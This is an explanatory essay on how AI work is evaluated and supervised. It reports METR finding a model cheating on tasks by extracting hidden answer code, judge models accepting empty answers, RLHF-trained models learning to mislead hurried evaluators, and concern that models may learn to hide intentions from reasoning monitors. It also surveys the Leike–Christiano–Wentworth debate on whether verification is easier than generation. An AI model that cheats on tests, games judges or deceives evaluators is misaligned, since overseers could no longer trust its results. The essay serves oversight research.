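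In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

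| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The longest tasks have the most influence on where the fitted curve drops to 50%. If cheating on those tasks counts as success, the curve stays above 50% across the full range of task lengths, so the estimate has to be extrapolated to work several weeks long. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it has no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

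Even under the usual rule, 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheat that METR failed to detect counts as a success. It could also be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated.

A scoring bug is a persistent error, so METR needs a different checker to look at how the model got its result. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

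### Model judges and empty answers

Tests can't grade an essay or an explanation, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Good judges do well on ordinary answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only about 65% of the time. When its verdicts were inconsistent, it usually favoured the answer shown first. Developers can remove this bias by asking in both orders and ignoring inconsistent verdicts, but not by repeating the question in the same order.

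In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a stranger error, which they found when a training run collapsed. Their model ended up writing only a short phrase that announced a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting it even though it had been given the right answer for comparison.

They then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, for questions from five datasets. For comparison, the table gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers that people had labelled as right or wrong:

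| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, on average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate at judging ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts more than four times as many empty ones, such as a single punctuation mark. Nobody could have predicted this from the accuracy figures, because people and models trying to solve a problem don't submit such answers, though a model in training might. A bigger judge isn't necessarily safer, since Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

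Most of these errors look persistent. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason before each verdict and then took a majority of five verdicts. If the 7-billion-parameter model had erred independently 12.6% of the time on every question, a majority of five would have been wrong less than 2% of the time. Its average false acceptance rate instead rose to 40.4%. The larger Qwen model's rate fell, but only to 50.9%. (They introduced reasoning and voting together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.)

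Hiding the question from the judge reduced false acceptances much more on maths than on open-ended questions. When Qwen2.5-72B was given only the response and the reference answer, its false acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer. Perhaps a judge that is also given the question sometimes checks that the reference answer fits it and largely ignores the response.

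Retraining came closest to fully fixing the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 ordinary examples of judging and added 20,000 in which the response was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%. The test phrases did not appear in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It still may not resist other tricks, such as phrases at the end of an answer that suggest self-checking or reflection, which Zhao and colleagues left for later work.

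Proofs written in prose are harder to grade, because a wrong proof can end with the right conclusion. In early 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues had two models grade attempts at that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the models gave up to twenty times as many points as the human graders. Judges had improved by later in 2025, when Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human grades. The best judge they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. That is far less reliable than Lean, and the figure again describes typical proofs, not proofs that a model has optimised to get past the judge.

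### When training targets the reviewer

Researchers usually measure tests and model judges against human judgment, but people make mistakes too, especially in a hurry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how those mistakes change when developers train a model to win approval. RLHF, or *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, usually means training against a reward model that imitates human raters.

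For a reading task, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A small Llama model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, they used APPS, a set of coding problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests of their own. Here is how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after training:

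| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of evaluators for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, imitation of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of all the answers on the reading task after training, which is worse than random guessing. On the programming task, they put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

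Training made the models' wrong answers harder to detect. On the reading task, the model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. On the programming task, the model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Evaluators then relied on running a few tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. A model trained on the true answers misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

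Wen and colleagues used a stand-in for human approval as the programming reward. They rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because they had noticed that their evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The stand-in correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

Those correlations also indicate that the evaluators often misjudged the same programs. Their verdicts correlated with the true answers at only 0.49. If two evaluators erred independently, their verdicts would correlate with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, but the actual figure was far higher. A vote among several evaluators would therefore have corrected far fewer errors than if they had erred independently.

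The study is two years old, used models with only about 7 billion parameters, and set short time limits. An expert with an afternoon would have done better. But people who rate answers for AI companies often spend only about a minute on each, so the time limits were not unusually short.

### Helping reviewers with critiques

One remedy is to have a model point out flaws for the reviewer to confirm. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques from a model. The improvement was about as large for flaws that human writers had deliberately hidden in summaries.

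Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model:

- *Generating* an answer.
- *Discriminating*, or deciding whether an answer contains a flaw.
- *Critiquing*, or stating the flaw so that a person can see it.

For 3-SAT, for example, a model generates an assignment, discriminates by saying whether the assignment satisfies the formula, and critiques by naming a clause the assignment doesn't satisfy. A model that discriminates well can filter its own answers. But if it discriminates better than it critiques, it can tell that something is wrong but can't explain what, so a supervisor has to take its verdict on trust.

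Larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but on most tasks their critiques improved enough to keep pace. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend, however, of the models' ability to critique answers catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They concluded that even the largest models probably had relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques. Those models date from the GPT-3 era, and the size of the gap may be very different now.

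Reviewers who find more flaws accept fewer wrong answers, but they will reject a good answer if they believe a mistaken critique. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

The recent SWE-Bench Pro audit divided the work in the same way, and its agents and engineers agreed fairly well. The engineers' most common label was never "not broken" for a task the agents had flagged, and their choice of category overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The clearest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the agents reported for 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers for 9.4%. The agents may have been weaker here because, unlike an unfair rejection, a wrong patch that passes leaves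 no error message to investigate. The two sets of verdicts were not fully independent, because the engineers could read the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion.

AI reviewers can read a model's reasoning as well as its answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating. This works only while models reason openly about what they are doing. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so visibly, and it credited OpenAI for not training the model on the content of its reasoning, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR warns that if a future model seems to misbehave much less, it may have learned to avoid detection.

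## The dispute over whether evaluation is easier than generation

Tests, model judges and hurried reviewers all accept some wrong answers. People might still be able to supervise AI systems that do a job better than they can, if judging the work is sufficiently easier than doing it. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, mostly in talks, blog posts and comment threads. They disagree partly because they use "easier" in two senses.

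### The case that judging is easier

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The proposal appeared on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Instead of solving alignment for every future system, people would build one system that is aligned just well enough to do useful alignment research, and use its results to align the next. They would have to recognise good research when they saw it. Leike wrote that he finds it a lot easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and asked what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. (If the judge makes occasional huge errors, the best-looking idea in a million may be worse than the best-looking idea in ten.)

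In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) presents "evaluation is easier than generation" as a general principle. He points to the belief that NP is larger than P, to spectators who can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and to shoppers who can choose a smartphone but not build one. He names cryptography as an exception, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He claims that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

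Leike expects people to need help judging some tasks. Someone who would miss most of the bugs in a large codebase can still check a bug that an AI assistant points out. He therefore sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, and they can judge level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. Together, they can supervise the training of the assistant used for level three, and so on.

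Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, made the boldest version of the claim in 2022, when he wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he named fields he had worked in or knew something about. He said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. He also said that confirming that general relativity explains the known phenomena is easier than inventing it, and that testing a graphics chip is easier than building one. He attached conditions to several of his examples. To judge a machine-learning paper, a reader needs more data than the paper usually contains, such as an independent replication or the code. To judge software, a reviewer should be able to use it, get clear explanations and have the programmer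 write good tests.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), connects the idea to training. According to his law, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
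4. The result of the check correlates with the solution's quality as tightly as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. He also gives counterexamples to the broader claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it's healthy would take years. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier, for example when someone writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

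Verifier's law predicts what AI will learn to do, not what people can supervise. Training improves whatever the check measures, and a check that correlates tightly with quality on ordinary answers meets a much weaker standard than soundness. For example, Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. But a layperson who sees that the site works still can't tell whether it stores passwords safely.

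### Plans nobody can check, and chairs that hurt

Christiano was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. As Christiano restates it, Yudkowsky's claim is that people couldn't verify an AI system's proposal for a *pivotal act*, meaning an action large enough to remove the danger from AI. A major contribution to alignment research might be one. If he is right, people can't check the plans they most need. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains that he isn't asking for provable alignment or a match with exact human values when he calls alignment lethally difficult.

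John Wentworth bases his objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* on everyday purchases, such as his keyboard, chair, refrigerator and water bottle. He believes that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice it in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. For example, a desk and chair may seem comfortable but hold his neck at a bad angle that only hurts hours later.

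Wentworth applies the same argument to software. Suppose a buyer receives a large piece of C code from a contractor and wants to know whether it does what they intended and whether it has security holes. Formal verification could in principle answer both questions, but Wentworth says that stating the intention formally takes at least as much work as writing the code. He expects outsourced alignment research to fail in the same way, with important flaws that nobody thinks to check for. He puts almost no probability on Christiano being basically right about this, but he still thinks outsourcing most alignment work has a real chance of succeeding.

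Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that verification is easy, not the claim that it is easier than generation. The second claim compares the difficulty of the two tasks, so flaws in a refrigerator count against it only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing them.

Suppose it takes 20 hours of research to discover that a chair will hurt your neck and 200 hours to build a better one. Checking is then ten times easier than making, as Christiano says. But a buyer who spends an hour choosing a chair still takes home a bad one, as Wentworth says. For supervision to work, checking has to be easy enough for the supervisor to do with the time and skill available, not just easier than making. A reader of Christiano's list agreed that verification is much easier than generation, but not that it is generally "easy enough".

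A defender of Christiano pointed out that people can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Wentworth accepted that qualities that are easy to check are usually easy to outsource. But he argued that if survival depends on even one property people can't check, they can't outsource alignment. His candidates for such a property include whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations the way ours do. The defender answered that people can detect some forms of deception, and that finding them would at least show whether a training method tends to produce deceptive systems.

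Shah doubts that the difficulty of verification matters much for the decision to delegate alignment research to AI. He imagines that AI progress will continue whatever safety researchers do, and that people have systems twice as smart as they are and must align ones four times as smart. If the first systems are aligned, their help improves the odds. If they aren't, he thinks further research by people alone is unlikely to change much. This argument supports using such systems once they exist, but it doesn't support building them. Shah says the difficulty of verification does matter for deciding whether to work on slowing AI down.

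### What the comparison with NP adds

NP requires an exact definition of a right answer and a fast program that tests for it. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that choosing a refrigerator isn't a "problem" in the complexity theorist's sense. Anyone can describe a slow procedure for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, but nobody can describe even a slow procedure for finding the refrigerator that best serves a person's long-term values. An AI system could supply a purported proof that it had found the right one, but Wentworth says he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

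So the appeal to NP doesn't support the claim about alignment research, except for parts that someone has already stated formally. Wentworth puts the probability that P = NP at 10% to 15%, but his argument would be the same if he put it at zero. The evidence for Leike's principle has to come from his other examples and Christiano's.

Leike's plan also needs more than NP. During his talk, an audience member compared his levels to the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. An NP claim has the form "there is a w that passes the test". One step up, a claim has the form

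> there is a w such that, for every b, the pair (w, b) passes the test.

Suppose w is a program, b is an alleged bug, and the pair passes if b isn't a real bug. The claim is then that a program without bugs exists. Judging a given program still means ruling out every b, which is a coNP problem, and P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect that to be easy. Leike has the assistant search for b, and says evaluation would be easier than generation if the assistant always found every bug. He considers it an open problem to know when people can trust an assistant whose work they can't judge directly.

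### Judging a result and judging a plan

Leike's sporting example works because the match has finished. In his talk, he called chess easy to evaluate because you only have to look at who won. But judging whether a move wins before anyone has played the rest of the game is about as hard as solving the game. Someone who reviews an AI system's plan before carrying it out also has to judge it without seeing the outcome.

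Much of what looks like easy checking in markets and engineering is correction after the fact. People learn that a product is bad by using it, sometimes for a long time, and later buyers benefit. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists technologies whose problems emerged only after huge development efforts, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Procter & Gamble began selling Crisco, a cooking fat made from partially hydrogenated oil, in 1911. A controlled trial in 1990 showed that the trans fats in such products worsen cholesterol levels, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not rule until 2015 that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe.

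Outcomes don't always reveal the mistake, either. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their parts correctly. When it fails, the person who made one small connector can't tell whether that part was at fault.

Markets also provide some evidence against Wentworth's view. One reader of his post says that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever design he hadn't noticed. Settling the question would require detailed research on many products, which nobody in the thread had done, and Wentworth agreed that testing his view would take a lot of work.

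Peer review is closer to what Leike has in mind, because reviewers judge research before anyone has used it. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 26% of the papers, and would have disagreed about roughly 35% if both had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate. More than half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste about papers near the cut-off, so it doesn't show that reviewers overlook errors.

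A 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues tested that directly. They put nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, who found 2.58 of them on average. Leike recommends much the same design for measuring oversight of AI. Researchers put a flaw in a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random, and measure whether an AI assistant helps them find the flaw. An audience member objected that evaluators, or their assistants, might learn to spot the tampering instead. The method also tests only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to insert.

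Even mathematicians can take years to find an error in a proof. They generally accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, until Percy Heawood refuted it eleven years later. Heawood's counterexample was easy to check once he had found it, which fits Leike's view that people can confirm a flaw when someone shows it to them.

### Rejecting whatever is unclear

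A supervisor doesn't need to recognise every good proposal. In the discussion of his post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike argued that precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, matters much more than recall, the share of good proposals that get accepted. More computing power can make up for low recall by producing more proposals.

Suppose 1% of proposals are correct, and a reviewer accepts half of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only 20% of the accepted proposals are then correct. A much stricter reviewer who accepts 5% of the correct ones and 0.01% of the wrong ones would raise that share to about 83%, but would accept only one proposal in about 1,670. If each review takes an hour, that is around ten months of full-time reading for one acceptance, so a program or another model would have to do most of the rejecting.

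Rejecting whatever seems unclear, like raising a score threshold, increases the share of accepted proposals that are correct only if it rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones. A reviewer may also feel sure about work they have misread. One commenter on Wentworth's post thinks this rarely happens to a good reviewer, and that a system designed to tolerate errors can survive a few such mistakes.

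Leike doubts that people alone can be precise enough to reject every bad alignment proposal, though he isn't certain of this for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He is more optimistic about people with AI assistants.

### A producer that learns what the reviewer likes

Wentworth's main objection in that discussion was that selecting proposals that look promising also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano thought that whether fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work depends on how long the evaluation lasts. He considered fooling them obviously easier when they have little time, but thought good work soon becomes the easier way to succeed when they have plenty of time and well-informed critics who point out holes. He similarly argued that someone who tries hard to make computer chips that people will judge useful will typically end up making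 useful chips.

Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction are good, because each added requirement shrinks the set enormously. Another participant illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a random promising text has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. Even if five years of study by Christiano cut the number of persuasive texts to 2¹⁵⁰, there would still be about a quadrillion of them for each correct one.

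Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to people. It would imply that almost all human work that looks like good alignment work is bad too, which he considered only partly true. Nobody picks documents at random, and a researcher who is trying to be right produces correct ideas far more often than the count implies. A model that has learned from such researchers might do the same. The important questions are how often the producer is right to begin with and how training changes that.

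Wentworth responded that people can trust both a human author's process and the finished text. Authors have some insight into how they reached a conclusion, and faking a whole line of thought is harder for a human than faking a result. He expects an AI system's thinking to be so different from ours that inventing a plausible human-style argument would be easier for it than actually following one. The exchange ended with Christiano calling obviously wrong the claim that evaluation is no easier than generation unless the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this looked like the core of their disagreement.

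The experiments so far support the first half of Christiano's position. When Wen and colleagues trained models against a stand-in for hurried evaluators, people accepted more wrong answers and the models hardly became more accurate. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with expert reviewers who have weeks to work and capable critics to help them. Kenton and colleagues took a small step in that direction with debate training, in which a critic kept the judge accurate for longer, but they used maths problems with known answers.

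Another suggestion in the thread is to train models to imitate existing alignment research instead of training them on reviewers' approval. This would remove the pressure to persuade reviewers, and its proponent thinks it could still speed up research substantially. However, models might have other hidden aims, and imitation doesn't directly train them to do better than the people they copy.

### Judging automated alignment research

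Leike also argues for delegation on the grounds that doing alignment research without AI doesn't avoid the evaluation problem. If people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they won't adopt good ones from human researchers either. A commenter on his post expects instead that people will be too easy to convince, and cites the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence that people tend to accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. Even if people learned to keep looking for flaws, they would need to know when it was safe to stop and run the system.

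The reply was that recognising a good cryptographic system, or an attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. The commenter then cited AES, the encryption standard that the US government chose in 2000 from 15 candidates in a public competition. By the commenter's rough guess, designing AES took about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. If so, most of the work went into learning how to evaluate ciphers, and there is still no proof that AES is secure.

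Others in the thread noted that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected those proposals for looking safe while being unsafe. Leike's argument that human research faces the same problem is therefore weaker when the AI's training rewards approval.

The extent of the problem depends on the kind of research. Wentworth thinks checking is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have precise formulations of their main concepts, which he thinks alignment lacks. Christiano responded that recognising a good formulation is easier than finding one. He places alignment between fields where checking is much easier than generation and fields that rest on complicated judgements, and he thinks different strands of alignment research fall at different points in that range.

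The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the field in a similar way in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He compares much alignment research to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating work and experiments provide feedback. He expects more trouble with work that resembles philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Someone still has to interpret the experiments and judge whether a test measures what its designers care about. A commenter on Wentworth's post instead expects theoretical work to be safer to delegate, since an AI system could supply a proof with it. That can work well when experts have already agreed on the statement to be proved, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but alignment has few such statements.

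Carlsmith also takes some comfort in companies having a reason to improve evaluation, since poor evaluation would slow the automation of other research too. One response to the essay doubts that this will help much. It argues that when a model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, the program doesn't work and its users notice, so companies will fix that kind of problem. They will do so without solving the harder problem of evaluating work like bridge designs and alignment research, where failure comes much later and may be catastrophic.
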